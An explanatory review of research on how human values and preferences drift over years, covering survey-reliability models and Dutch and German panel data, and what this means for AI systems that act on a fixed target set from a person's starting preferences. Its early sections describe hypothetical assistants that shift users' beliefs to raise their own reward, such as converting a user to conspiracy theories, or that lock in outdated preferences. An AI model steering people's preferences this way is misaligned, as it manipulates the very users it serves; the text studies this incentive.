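# How fast human preferences and values change, and how long an AI target fixed at a person's starting preferences stays accurate

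## What does it mean for an AI's fixed target to go stale?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act on what people want. One straightforward approach is to find out a person's preferences on some starting date and have the system act on them. This gives the system a fixed target, an objective that matches the person's preferences on the starting date and is not updated afterwards. The match tends to get worse as the person changes. Drift is real change in a person's preferences over time, as opposed to random variation in their survey answers. A fixed target is stale once the person's preferences have drifted too far from it for it to be useful.

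*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with a hypothetical user, Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant can either follow her earlier instruction and refuse, or follow her current request and place the order. The example leaves open why she changed her request. If she is having the craving she foresaw, the old instruction still describes her well. If she has reconsidered how much she is willing to give up for her health, the target is stale. Whether the assistant should follow her earlier instruction or her current request is a moral question that measurement alone cannot settle.

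### Scoring by old preferences or by current ones

The usual mathematical model of an AI agent is the Markov decision process. At each step t, the world is in state sₜ, the agent takes action aₜ, and the world moves to state sₜ₊₁. A reward function R scores each step, and the agent tries to maximize the total score over H steps. Normally R stays the same throughout, but Carroll and colleagues let it change with the person. They write θₜ for the person's "cognitive state" at step t, which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person would judge the AI's actions.

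The fixed target then has a simple form, which they call the initial-reward objective:

U(initial) = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀), summed from t = 0 to H − 1

Under a fixed target, every step, however late, gets the score the person would have given it at the start. On one reading, a common way to train AI comes close to this. Developers first learn a model of what someone wants, then train the system to score well on that model.

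The alternative, the real-time reward objective, differs by one subscript:

U(current) = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ), summed from t = 0 to H − 1

Now each step is scored by the preferences the person has at that step. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time work roughly this way, since each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

Under the second formula, the AI can raise its score by changing the person. In another of the paper's examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob would rate exposure at −100 and being left alone at 10, but once he believes the theories, he rates further exposure at 100. Over three steps, exposure totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone totals 30. A system that maximises current reward therefore has an incentive to convert him.

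A fixed target protects the original Bob against this. But if Bob already believes the theories on the starting date, the initial-reward objective favours keeping him a believer and pulling him back if he changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They add that relearning his preferences now and then might not help, because a locked-in Bob may ask for more of the same.

To say whether an AI has changed someone, one needs to know how they would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues call this baseline the natural reward evolution:

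P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ at step H − 1 | the AI always does nothing)

This baseline is the probability of each path that the person's preferences might take if the AI never acted. On this definition, an AI influences someone when its behaviour changes those probabilities. A fixed target can go stale because the person would have changed anyway or because the AI's actions changed them, and the baseline helps distinguish the two. Long-running surveys that began before people had AI assistants mostly provide evidence about the first kind of change.

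In practice the two can be hard to distinguish. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate people whose assistants keep a running model of their values. At each step the model moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's present values, and the assistant pulls the user some way back towards the model. If λ is zero, the target is fixed, and it might look accurate after ten years partly because the assistant had kept the person's values near it. The simulation cannot show how strong this pull is in real life, because its rates of change are assumptions.

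Carroll and colleagues argue that there is no limit to how badly a fixed target can score by a person's later preferences. They adapt a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but he does not pursue it on his own. An assistant that maximises his initial reward urges him on until he becomes a poet and finds that he dislikes the life. The assistant keeps urging him because his initial preferences favour it. By his current preferences each further step scores −10, so a hundred steps total −1,000. The assistant would behave the same way if each step scored −10,000, because it only counts his initial preferences, so the total has no lower limit.

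Derek's case proves that terrible outcomes are possible, but it gives no reason to think they are typical. His preferences reverse completely, and the assistant causes the reversal. When someone's preferences drift slowly and their priorities stay broadly the same, a fixed target could do very little harm. The paper's therapy chatbot example is closer to ordinary drift. The chatbot learns what a user named Charlie wants at a time when he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and it may keep encouraging them even if he was bound to question them later.

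Carroll and colleagues do not measure how fast preferences change. They assume that the AI's designers already know every reward function a person might have and how one changes into another, and they argue that the moral difficulties remain even then. They come closest to giving a timescale when they remark that the same method of learning someone's preferences would surely give different results if used twice, say, 80 years apart. Finding out whether a fixed target stays accurate for months or for decades requires evidence about people.

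A system can also serve an old target without anyone choosing that. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) gave 25 AI models the full history of six months of simulated conversation with users whose preferences changed after events in their lives. All 25 still picked the answer that suited the outdated preference more often than they would have if their mistakes had been spread evenly across the wrong answers.

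### What a target might record

"Preferences" covers many things, and there is no reason to expect them all to change at the same speed. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) separate short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values, and criticise alignment methods that treat them as one stable quantity. Research on rates of change divides preferences slightly differently, because psychologists, economists and political scientists each measure different aspects of a person.

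Some of the longest records of how people change track personality traits, which reflect preferences only indirectly. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, use kindness to explain how traits differ from values. Someone with the trait tends to behave kindly, while someone who holds kindness as a value is motivated to be kind, whether or not they manage it. The two often go together, but a person could become much more disciplined without any change in what they want. Stable traits are therefore only weak evidence that an AI's fixed target is still accurate.

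Basic values are a better candidate for an AI's fixed target. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines them as broad life priorities and identifies ten types: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). He arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides, so someone who comes to care more about security will often care less about stimulation. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) describes values as less responsive to circumstances than attitudes or needs are.

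Life goals and opinions are more specific. A goal might be to have children or run a company, and an opinion might concern the right level of tax. Attitudes to risk determine how much uncertainty someone will accept for the chance of a better outcome. An AI would need to know this before it managed their savings or helped them choose a medical treatment. Tastes cover food, music, and how a person likes an assistant to answer.

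Some wants also change from moment to moment. A person who has just eaten breakfast does not want another one, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that this should count as a change in preferences. Their framework leaves the question open, partly because current methods of learning what people want cannot cleanly separate a lasting preference from hunger, mood or mistaken belief. A target that someone set while hungry could be wrong by the afternoon even if their lasting preferences had not drifted.

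It also matters whether the target records a goal or a means to it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an assistant that they enjoy cycling to work every day and, months later, that they have broken a leg. Advice about the commute now has to change, even though the user may love cycling as much as ever and still want to get to work. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people often keep a goal but change what they do to pursue it, so a target made of particular actions should go stale sooner than one made of the goals behind them. Alice's instruction includes both. Her wish to be healthy might last the rest of her life, but the complete ban on fast food might stop making sense as soon as she recovers.

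### Three measures of stability

Researchers who follow the same people over time measure change in several ways, which can give completely different results. Rank-order stability is the correlation between people's scores on one measure at two dates. It is high when those who scored above others at the start still do so later. Mean-level change is the rise or fall in a group's average score as the group ages. Profile stability is the degree to which a person's ordering of several values stays the same.

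Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cleo each rate the values of security, benevolence and self-direction from 0 to 10. Their scores are below, in that order, followed by two imaginary outcomes ten years later.

| Person | At the start | Later, if everyone gains 3 points on security | Later, if Ana and Cleo trade scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3, 7, 5 | 6, 7, 5 | 5, 9, 7 |
| Ben | 4, 8, 6 | 7, 8, 6 | 4, 8, 6 |
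| Cleo | 5, 9, 7 | 8, 9, 7 | 3, 7, 5 |

When everyone gains on security, rank-order stability is 1 for all three values, because Cleo still scores above Ben and Ben above Ana. But the average for security has risen from 4 to 7, and each person now ranks security, which used to come last, above self-direction. Profile stability, the correlation between each person's old and new rankings of the values, is only 0.5.

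The trade between Ana and Cleo has the opposite effect. The group's average for each value stays the same, and each person keeps the same ordering of values, so profile stability is 1. Rank-order stability is −1, the minimum. But most people rate most values as important, so researchers often subtract each person's own average to get relative priorities. Here, that gives all three people identical priorities from the start (−2, 2 and 0), and the trade no longer shows up in the scores.

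The measures also disagree in real data, though less sharply. Leijen and colleagues applied all three to 1,599 Dutch people followed from 2008 to 2020. The average importance of achievement barely changed in any generation, but the correlation between individuals' scores at the two dates was only 0.41. People's positions relative to one another had shifted, although some of the shortfall from 1 is measurement error rather than drift. *Sixteen going on sixty six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019), a study of personality over 50 years, added a fourth measure, how much each individual changed.

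For an AI that serves one person, profile stability is often the most relevant of these, since the AI mostly trades one of that person's priorities against another. Ana's assistant does not need to know whether she values security more than Ben does. Unfortunately, studies most readily report rank-order stability, which would have made her target look accurate in the first outcome above.

### How far, and at what cost

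Staleness raises the questions of how far the person's preferences have moved from the target and how much worse off that gap leaves them when the AI acts on the target.

Ana's case shows why the answers can differ. Suppose everyone's security score has risen, Ana's scores measure the benefit she would get, and her assistant still uses her old scores. If it has to choose between a secure job and one with more freedom, it picks freedom, which is now worth 5 to her, when security would have been worth 6. She gets five-sixths of the benefit she could have had. If a job that lets her help other people is also on offer, the assistant correctly picks that one, because benevolence was her highest value before and still is. Her values have changed just as much in this case, but she loses no benefit.

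*DynamicMem* (2026), a benchmark, tested five AI memory systems on simulated users whose habits and preferences changed over 15 months. As the months passed, the systems got steadily worse at reconstructing a user's profile, but no worse at tasks that relied on it. Because the users were simulated, the result is only suggestive about real people.

The harm a stale target does also depends on the stakes of the decision. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, point out that when someone's taste in films changes, an out-of-date recommender leaves them with a less enjoyable evening. If the same person has changed their mind about which patients should get a kidney first, an AI that applies their earlier view could send the organ to the wrong patient.

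## How can real change be told apart from survey noise?

People often answer the same question differently within days, too soon for their preferences to have drifted. Keswani and colleagues asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Each person did three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six of the choices came up twice in every session. People departed from their usual answer about 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts about the patients favoured the same patient.

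Much of this is probably noise, because people lose focus and can answer a close call either way. The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, though the link was weak (a rank correlation of −0.12). This might be an early sign of drift. But many participants also relied on fewer facts in later sessions, and it was impossible to tell from the answers alone whether they had worked out what mattered to them or were just tired.

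In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans the same 88 questions twice, a few weeks apart. On average, a person's two sets of answers scored 81.7% for agreement, where random guessing would score 59.2%. The group's overall answers hardly changed. On one question about a risky vaccine, 45.1% refused it the first time and 44.8% the second. Random errors mostly cancel out in an average of 2,000 people, but an AI that serves one person has only that person's answers to use.

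Survey noise affects how to judge a fixed target's accuracy. When Toubia and colleagues had a language model predict people's answers from everything else they had said, its accuracy was 71.7%. People repeated their own answers with only 81.7% accuracy, so much of the model's shortfall from 100% came from their inconsistency. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) therefore reports such scores as a share of people's agreement with themselves, which gives the model about 88% here. A fixed target that doesn't match some of a person's answers after ten years may have missed nearly as many after two weeks.

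### What a correlation of 0.5 means

Suppose that each person's survey score is their true score plus a random error, and that the errors at one date have nothing to do with the errors at another. Reliability, R, is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from their true scores. The errors add to the variation at each date but do nothing to make the two dates match. If R is the same both times, then:

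observed correlation = R × error-free correlation

If nobody changes, the error-free correlation is 1 and the observed correlation equals the measure's reliability, R. A measure with a reliability of 0.5 would therefore produce an observed correlation of 0.5 in a population that had not changed. With a reliability of 0.7, the same observed correlation would imply an error-free correlation of 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71.

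Even without measurement error, a correlation between two surveys describes how consistently a group of people keep their relative positions on one measure. It does not measure how many of one person's values changed, so a correlation of 0.5 does not mean that half of them did. The correlation would be 0.5 if half the group kept exactly their old scores while the other half drew new ones at random. It could also be 0.5 if everyone shifted somewhat.

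Reliability varies a great deal between measures. A meta-analysis of measures of attitudes to risk by Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimated an average reliability of 0.61 for people's ratings of their own willingness to take risks, and 0.25 for behavioural tasks such as choosing between lotteries. On a task with reliability that low, people would appear to have changed a great deal even if their attitudes had stayed the same.

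Survey noise lowers the correlation between people's earlier and later answers by about the same amount however soon they are asked again, while the effect of real change builds up over the years. *Personality Over Time* (Replication Index, 2021), a historical review by the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, uses this difference to reinterpret a well-known summary of personality research. The raw correlations in that summary were 0.55 after one year, 0.52 after five and 0.49 after ten. If the first year's drop from 1 to 0.55 had been real change, and people had kept changing at that rate, the correlation after five years would have been 0.05. Nearly all of the first drop must therefore have been noise, and Schimmack's corrected correlation for one year is 0.98.

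### Conley and Heise: everything fades

To estimate drift from figures like these, researchers need a model of how it builds up. The sociologist David Heise proposed a simple one in 1969. Let s be the annual stability, the error-free correlation between people's true scores in one year and the next. If change continues at the same rate and each year's change builds on the last, the correlation after t years is:

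observed correlation = R × sᵗ

Correlations over two intervals are enough to solve for R and s. Schimmack does this with figures published in 1955 by the psychologist E. Lowell Kelly, who surveyed engaged couples and then surveyed them again some 20 years later. For religious values, the correlation was 0.75 over one year and 0.60 over 20. Dividing the second by the first cancels R and leaves s¹⁹ = 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8, so s is 0.988. Reliability is then 0.75 / 0.988 = 0.76, and the error-free correlation after ten years is 0.89, which means religious values were much more stable than they looked from the raw figures.

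In 1984, James Conley used the same approach on 60 long-running studies of adults and estimated the annual stability of personality at about 0.98. That implies a correlation of 0.82 after ten years and 0.36 after 50. *Beyond stability* (1992) also gives his estimates for intelligence (0.995) and for self-opinion, which was mostly satisfaction with life (0.93). The small difference between these annual figures becomes large over 40 years, when the implied correlations are 0.82 for intelligence and 0.05 for self-opinion.

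If s is below 1, the correlation falls toward zero over time. A fixed target based on such a measure would eventually predict the person's position no better than a target based on a stranger.

### Adding a part that lasts

Some differences between people might never fade, because genes and early experiences, for example, could keep pulling someone back towards the same outlook. The Meta-Analytic Stability and Change model in *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being* (Anusic and Schimmack, 2016) allows for this by splitting people's true scores into two unrelated parts.

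The stable component, c, is the share of the true differences between people that stays however long the interval. The remaining share, 1 − c, changes in the way Heise assumed. After t years, the stable component still contributes c to the correlation, while the changing part contributes (1 − c) × sᵗ. Multiplying by R accounts for the noise:

observed correlation after t years = R × [c + (1 − c) × sᵗ]

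In this formula, s is the annual stability of the changing part alone. When c is zero, the formula reduces to the older model. If c is above zero, the correlation falls quickly at first and then levels off at R × c.

The two models can be impossible to tell apart for years. Suppose that, in one population, all differences fade slowly (c = 0, s = 0.98). In another, 70% of the differences last and the rest fade fairly quickly (c = 0.7, s = 0.90). The error-free correlations are:

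| Years between surveys | c = 0, s = 0.98 | c = 0.7, s = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 12 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 40 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

After 12 years, the correlation is 0.785 in both populations (0.98¹² in the first and 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.90¹² in the second). A study that surveyed people only at the start and 12 years later would get the same result from both, even with a perfect measure. After 40 years, the correlation is 0.45 in the first population and 0.70 in the second. An AI target set at age 28 would look equally accurate at 40 in either population, but by 68 it would be much less accurate in the first than in the second.

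This is a serious limit because studies of about 12 years, such as the Dutch survey of values from 2008 to 2020, are much more common than studies of 40 years. It matters less for shorter forecasts, since the two columns never differ by more than about 0.03 in the first 12 years.

### How many surveys it takes

Two surveys produce only one correlation, which isn't enough to separate the noise in the first survey, the noise in the second, and the real change between them. A raw correlation of 0.55 might come from a noisy measure of something that never changes, or from a perfect measure of something that changes a lot.

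Three surveys are enough for Heise's model, because it assumes that c is zero. Write r₁₂ for the correlation between the first and second surveys, and so on. Then:

R = (r₁₂ × r₂₃) / r₁₃

In an example from another Replication Index post, the correlations are 0.64 between the first two surveys, 0.32 between the second and third, and 0.256 between the first and third. Reliability is 0.64 × 0.32 / 0.256 = 0.8. Dividing the first two correlations by 0.8 gives the stability with measurement error removed, which is 0.8 over the first gap and 0.4 over the second.

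If the model includes a stable component, researchers need correlations over at least three different lengths of time. Three surveys are enough if they are unevenly spaced. For instance, surveys in 2000, 2002 and 2010 give gaps of two, eight and ten years. If the surveys are evenly spaced, researchers need four, because three surveys five years apart give only gaps of five and ten years. With only three correlations, the model's three quantities can usually be adjusted to match the data even if the model is wrong, so testing the model requires a correlation over a fourth length of time.

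Suppose a study surveys people four times, five years apart, and that R = 0.7, c = 0.7 and s = 0.90. The correlations over five, ten and 15 years are 0.614, 0.563 and 0.533, falling by 0.051 and then by 0.030. The second fall is 0.59 times the first. This ratio equals s⁵, so s is 0.90, and c and R can then be calculated. If there were no stable component and the correlation were instead multiplied by 0.98 each year, the falls would be 0.061 and 0.055, so the curve would flatten more slowly.

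This method is fragile. If the ten-year correlation were 0.573 instead of 0.563, the same calculation would give a stable component below zero, which is impossible. In a survey of 1,000 people, chance alone typically moves a correlation of this size by about 0.02. Heise's simpler model has a similar weakness. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* (1999) used real and simulated data to show that the model's reliability estimates can vary widely from sample to sample, and that small departures from the assumed pattern of decay can bias them badly.

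This problem arises in Schimmack's analysis of data from Midlife in the United States, which surveyed people three times, about ten years apart. For neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.80 over the two ten-year gaps and 0.72 over the full 20 years. He had already used the pattern of answers within each survey to remove some of the error. In Heise's model, the correlations decline slowly because some error remained, which gives a reliability of 0.87 and an error-free correlation of about 0.91 over ten years. But if no error remained, the same data fit a stable component of about 0.69 and a ten-year correlation of 0.79. These are quite different amounts of change, and three evenly spaced surveys are not enough to tell which is right.

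Because surveys are scarce, researchers pool many studies with different intervals between surveys. Using this method, Anusic and Schimmack attributed 83% of the reliable differences in personality to the stable component. Schimmack has since suggested that their model overstates that share. For older adults, the model predicts almost the same correlation over ten years as over 20, but in the midlife data correlations were still falling over that period.

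Pooling surveys also mixes the effect of time with differences in survey quality. Bagaïni and colleagues collected 74,264 correlations between repeated measures of attitudes to risk. The time between measurements explained 6.8% of the variation in these correlations, while the survey programme explained 18.8%. If the better-run surveys also followed people for longer, people would seem to change less than they do.

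### What can still mislead

The formula assumes that errors are random and new each time, but some habits in how people answer surveys last for years. Some people tend to agree with whatever a question says, and others prefer the ends of the scale. *The Stability of Extreme Response Style and Acquiescence Over 8 Years* (2016) tracked both habits in a German panel and found that lasting differences between people explained 49 to 59% of the variation in them. In the midlife data, the correlation for the habit of agreeing was about as high over 20 years (0.54) as over ten (0.53).

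In the formula, a habit of agreeing with survey statements looks just like a stable component. Even if people's opinions had changed completely, those who liked to agree would still score high both times. Researchers can limit this by wording half of the questions so that agreeing lowers the score. Subtracting each person's average rating from their answers, as studies of values often do, also helps.

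Repeating a survey can also change the answers. *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey* (Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche, 2017) found convincing evidence that taking part once in this long-running American survey affected later answers to at least some questions. In a comment on Schimmack's post, Conley suggested that people's practice with the same questionnaire explained why the midlife data showed even higher stability than his own figure of 0.98.

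Studies that measure a preference with a single question have little protection against noise. Hout and Hastings (2016), in *Reliability of the Core Items in the General Social Survey*, estimated the reliability of 293 of that survey's questions from people who answered three times. Reliability was above 0.85 for 62 questions, between 0.70 and 0.85 for 71, and below 0.70 for more than half. Questions about facts were generally more reliable than questions about opinions. Fifteen questions were below 0.40, and most of those concerned discrimination or racial stereotypes.

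Averaging several questions about the same thing reduces survey noise, because their errors partly cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k equally good questions as kR / (1 + (k − 1)R), where R is the reliability of a single question. Four questions with a reliability of 0.40 each would have a combined reliability of 0.73.

However, correcting for error can also remove real but temporary change. The General Social Survey panels ran through the recession of 2007–09. Suppose many people became more worried about money in 2008 but had recovered by 2010. Their 2006 and 2010 answers would match each other better than either matched their 2008 answers, and the three-survey formula would treat the temporary change as low reliability. The same can happen with changes in mood. Anusic and Schimmack found that measures of mood and emotion were less reliable than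 measures of life satisfaction or self-esteem, but no less stable after correcting for reliability. A target meant to last for years can reasonably leave out passing moods, but an assistant choosing tonight's dinner may need to know about them.

Dropout can make preferences look more stable than they are, if people who divorce, move or fall ill are more likely both to leave a study and to change their preferences. Of the 2,509 people who completed the first *Twin-2K-500* survey, 2,058 completed the fourth about a month later. In the kidney study, only 132 of the 1,410 participants finished all five sessions and passed every attention check. Studies that last for decades have far more time to lose people.

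People can also come to understand a question differently even when its wording stays the same. Someone asked about financial security might think of rent at 25 and a pension at 65. Their answer could stay the same even though what they want has changed, or it could change only because they read the question differently. Updating the wording avoids some confusion but makes the answers harder to compare. For example, when Toubia and colleagues reused an old experiment about video rental shops, they changed the shops to coffee shops. Researchers who ask several questions on one subject can at least check whether the answers still relate to one another as they used to.

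None of these corrections detects change that everyone shares, such as the equal gains on security that left Ana, Ben and Cleo's rank-order stability at 1. The formula could give an annual stability of 1 even if everyone's priorities had shifted in the same direction.

Profile stability can pick up such a shift, but it also needs careful reading, because most people's profiles have a lot in common and even two strangers' profiles tend to match somewhat. Wright and Jackson (2022), in *Are Some People More Consistent?*, point out that a person's profile correlation might therefore fall over time to this shared level and no further. A correlation of 0.6 between someone's old and new profiles is much weaker evidence of stability if two strangers' profiles would correlate at 0.5.

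## How much do people's basic values change over decades?

Researchers often combine neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle into four groups. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) is opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-enhancement (power and achievement) is opposite self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). Hedonism, the pursuit of pleasure, lies between openness to change and self-enhancement.

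The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people form their values in youth and mostly keep them, so a society's values change mainly because younger generations replace older ones. Other researchers expect values to keep changing as people take on new roles and age. If Inglehart is right, an AI target fixed to a person's values at age 30 could stay accurate for the rest of their life. Testing this requires following the same people for many years, and few studies have done that with Schwartz's values.

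### The Dutch panel, 2008 to 2020

Leijen and colleagues used an internet panel of households recruited at random from the Dutch population register. In seven surveys, members rated the importance of 36 possible guiding principles, such as "freedom" or "a comfortable life", from 1 to 7. The researchers turned these ratings into scores for nine of Schwartz's values, leaving out tradition. They then subtracted each person's average, so the scores show relative priorities.

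The correlation between one survey and the next, averaged over the nine values, was between 0.525 and 0.549 whether the gap was one, two or three years. Over the 12 years from 2008 to 2020, it was 0.441. Self-direction had the highest 12-year correlation (0.48) and power the lowest (0.38).

The youngest generation was the least stable:

| Generation | Average age in 2008 | People | Rank-order stability | Mean profile stability | Median profile stability |
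|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millennials (born 1980–92) | 21 | 106 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Generation X (1965–79) | 37 | 343 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Baby boomers (1946–64) | 54 | 865 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Silent generation (1925–45) | 68 | 285 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Everyone | 50 | 1,599 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

The figures for Millennials are less certain because the study included only 106 of them. Mean profile stability was also slightly lower in the oldest generation than among the baby boomers, though this could be chance. Leijen and colleagues suggest that awareness of death might change people's priorities late in life, or that cognitive decline might make their survey answers less reliable.

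Individuals varied much more than generations did. For a quarter of people, the correlation between their old and new rankings of the nine values was below 0.47, and for another quarter it was above 0.84. One person kept exactly the same ranking, and another almost reversed theirs (a correlation of −0.97).

A person would score the median of 0.70 if their second and fifth priorities traded places, their sixth and ninth did the same, and every other value, including the most important one, kept the same rank. Some of this reshuffling is noise, since one careless answer can reverse the order of two values with nearly equal scores. A one-year figure would show how much is noise, but Leijen and colleagues calculated profile stability only over the full 12 years.

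### How much of this is drift?

The one-year rank-order correlation was 0.532 from 2008 to 2009 and 0.549 from 2013 to 2014, an average of 0.5405. Most of the drop from 1 must be noise, because the correlation was still 0.44 after 12 years.

Heise's model gives an estimate of how much, with R for reliability and s for annual stability:

R × s = 0.5405

R × s¹² = 0.441

Dividing the second equation by the first gives s¹¹ = 0.816, so s is 0.982. Reliability is then 0.5405 / 0.982 = 0.55. Corrected for measurement error, the correlation after 12 years is 0.982¹² = 0.80, so the raw figure of 0.44 greatly understated how stable people's values were.

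The two-year and three-year gaps played no part in this calculation, so they can test it:

| Gap | Observed correlations | Average | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.532, 0.549 | 0.541 | 0.541 (used to fit the model) |
| 2 years | 0.529, 0.541 | 0.535 | 0.531 |
| 3 years | 0.525, 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.521 |
| 12 years | 0.441 | 0.441 | 0.441 (used to fit the model) |

The model's predictions are within 0.005 both times. But this is an easy test, because any model of slow change would predict much the same over two or three years. Correlations over six or nine years would be a better test, but the published table covers only seven of the 21 possible pairs of the seven surveys.

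Besides relying on the assumptions of Heise's model, the calculation treats the average of nine values as if it were one measure and combines people of all ages. If people's answering habits persisted from year to year, their values would have changed more than one would infer from 0.80.

Adding a stable component of 70% makes little difference over this period. The annual stability of the changing part is then about 0.91, and the error-free correlation after 12 years is 0.79. After 30 years the correlation would be 0.72, compared with 0.57 without a stable component. The Dutch data therefore support a correlation of about 0.8 after 12 years fairly well, but don't establish how much it falls over the next few decades.

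Correcting each value separately changes their order of stability. Power had the lowest correlation over 12 years, but it also had the lowest over one year (0.47), perhaps because the researchers measured it with a single item, social recognition. After correction, its 12-year correlation is 0.79, slightly higher than for benevolence and security (both 0.76). Self-direction is still the most stable, at 0.85. Chance could explain much of the difference between values, since it typically moves a single correlation of this size by about 0.02 in a sample of 1,599.

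There are no published one-year correlations for individual generations. If reliability was 0.55 in every generation, the 12-year correlation, corrected for measurement error, was about 0.62 for Millennials and 0.84 for baby boomers. But younger people may have answered less consistently, in which case 0.62 is too low.

Evidence from other studies is mixed on whether 0.982 a year is typical. Replication Index calculated a similar figure, 0.988, for religious values from Kelly's couples. But Thalmayer, Saucier and colleagues (2019), in *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood*, found signs of faster change. They surveyed 864 American adults up to four times, a year apart, about self-interest and concern for others. For materialism, the correlation was 0.82 over one year and 0.75 over three. By the same method, that implies an annual stability of 0.956 and a correlation, corrected for measurement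 error, of 0.59 after 12 years. However, materialism is not one of Schwartz's values, and extrapolating from three years to 12 magnifies any error. Part of a value could also fade quickly while the rest lasts, which would make the drop steeper in the early years than later.

All these figures come from people's descriptions of themselves, which they might repeat out of habit. One check is to ask someone who knows them. *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* compared both kinds of report over three years, and other people's reports of a person's values were no less stable than the person's own. This makes habit a less likely explanation, although friends and relatives can also be slow to revise their impressions.

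### Do values keep changing after youth?

Leijen and colleagues concluded that values change mainly among young people. They fitted a straight-line trend to each value over the 12 years. Among Millennial women without higher education, their estimates imply that the relative importance of stimulation fell by about 0.55 points on the seven-point scale and that of power by about 0.43. Security rose by about 0.36, and self-direction and universalism by about 0.20 each. For baby boomers with the same background, stimulation fell by only 0.17 and security rose by 0.18. The oldest generation hardly changed on average, and no generation changed its average rating of hedonism, achievement or conformity.

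Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, concluded that values keep developing throughout life, but more slowly than in youth. They used two German panels. One followed 242 peace activists and sympathisers, most of them highly educated, from 1999 to 2017, as their average age rose from 28 to 46. The other covered 7,833 people of a similar generation from a representative survey of the general population, and ran from 1990, when their average age was 21, to 2016, when it was 45.

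On a nine-point scale, the activists' average rating of conservation rose from 4.67 to 5.16. Self-transcendence rose by 0.22, and self-enhancement fell by 0.20. Openness to change fell from 4.76 to 4.58 over the first ten years and then returned to 4.76. Surveying them only in 1999 and 2017 would have shown no change in openness.

In the general population, openness fell by 0.43 on a four-point scale over the 26 years, and conservation rose by 0.36 to 0.40, depending on education. Self-enhancement fell and self-transcendence rose. Most of the change happened between people's mid-twenties and mid-thirties, and the averages had largely levelled off by their late forties. People's positions relative to one another also became more stable as they got older. Across the four groups of values, correlations between people's scores in 1990 and 1992 were 0.35 to 0.55, while those between 2012 and 2016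 were 0.56 to 0.72, despite the longer gap.

These results conflict less with the Dutch ones than the conclusions suggest. Neither German panel followed people much past 50, so neither shows what happens in later adulthood. The Dutch study also found change in middle age, among Generation X and baby boomers. Both studies are consistent with rapid change in the twenties and early thirties, then slower change.

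*Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) is a closer comparison because it uses the same Dutch panel. It studied people aged 25 to 70 from 2008 to 2019. On average, universalism rose by 0.021 standard deviations a year and hedonism by 0.008, while stimulation and achievement each fell by 0.015. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread. Benevolence, conformity and self-direction showed no significant average change.

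Benevolence and conformity became more important to younger adults and less important to older ones. Stimulation and achievement fell among younger adults and levelled off later in life. Universalism rose at about the same rate at 39 as at 59. Smallenbroek and Stanciu concluded that most values settle around people's fifties, except for universalism and, among women, hedonism. The two Dutch studies therefore disagree about two or three values in later life but agree that change slows for most of the others.

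### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from who each study included. Leijen and colleagues kept only people who had answered all seven surveys, 24% of those who rated their values in 2008. Smallenbroek and Stanciu included anyone with at least one complete set of answers, 10,860 people in all. This second sample resembles the Dutch population more closely, but its members answered only about three surveys on average. Those who took part only once provide no direct evidence of change.

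People who stay in a panel may have different values from those who leave. In the Australian study by Lake and colleagues, those who stayed for two years initially cared more about security and less about stimulation, achievement and power than those who left. This is a reason to be careful with a sample that has lost three-quarters of its members, though it doesn't prove that people who stay also change less.

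The two Dutch teams also used different survey items to measure each value. Leijen and colleagues counted "freedom" towards self-direction and "wisdom" towards universalism, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu did the reverse. This may help explain why the first team found that self-direction rose among younger people and the second found no change. The two teams later worked together on a common method in *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* (Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues, 2025), but found no suitable items for power or tradition. Their two items for self-direction, "creative" and "wisdom", had an internal reliability of only 0.18, which means that people's answers to the two items were only weakly related.

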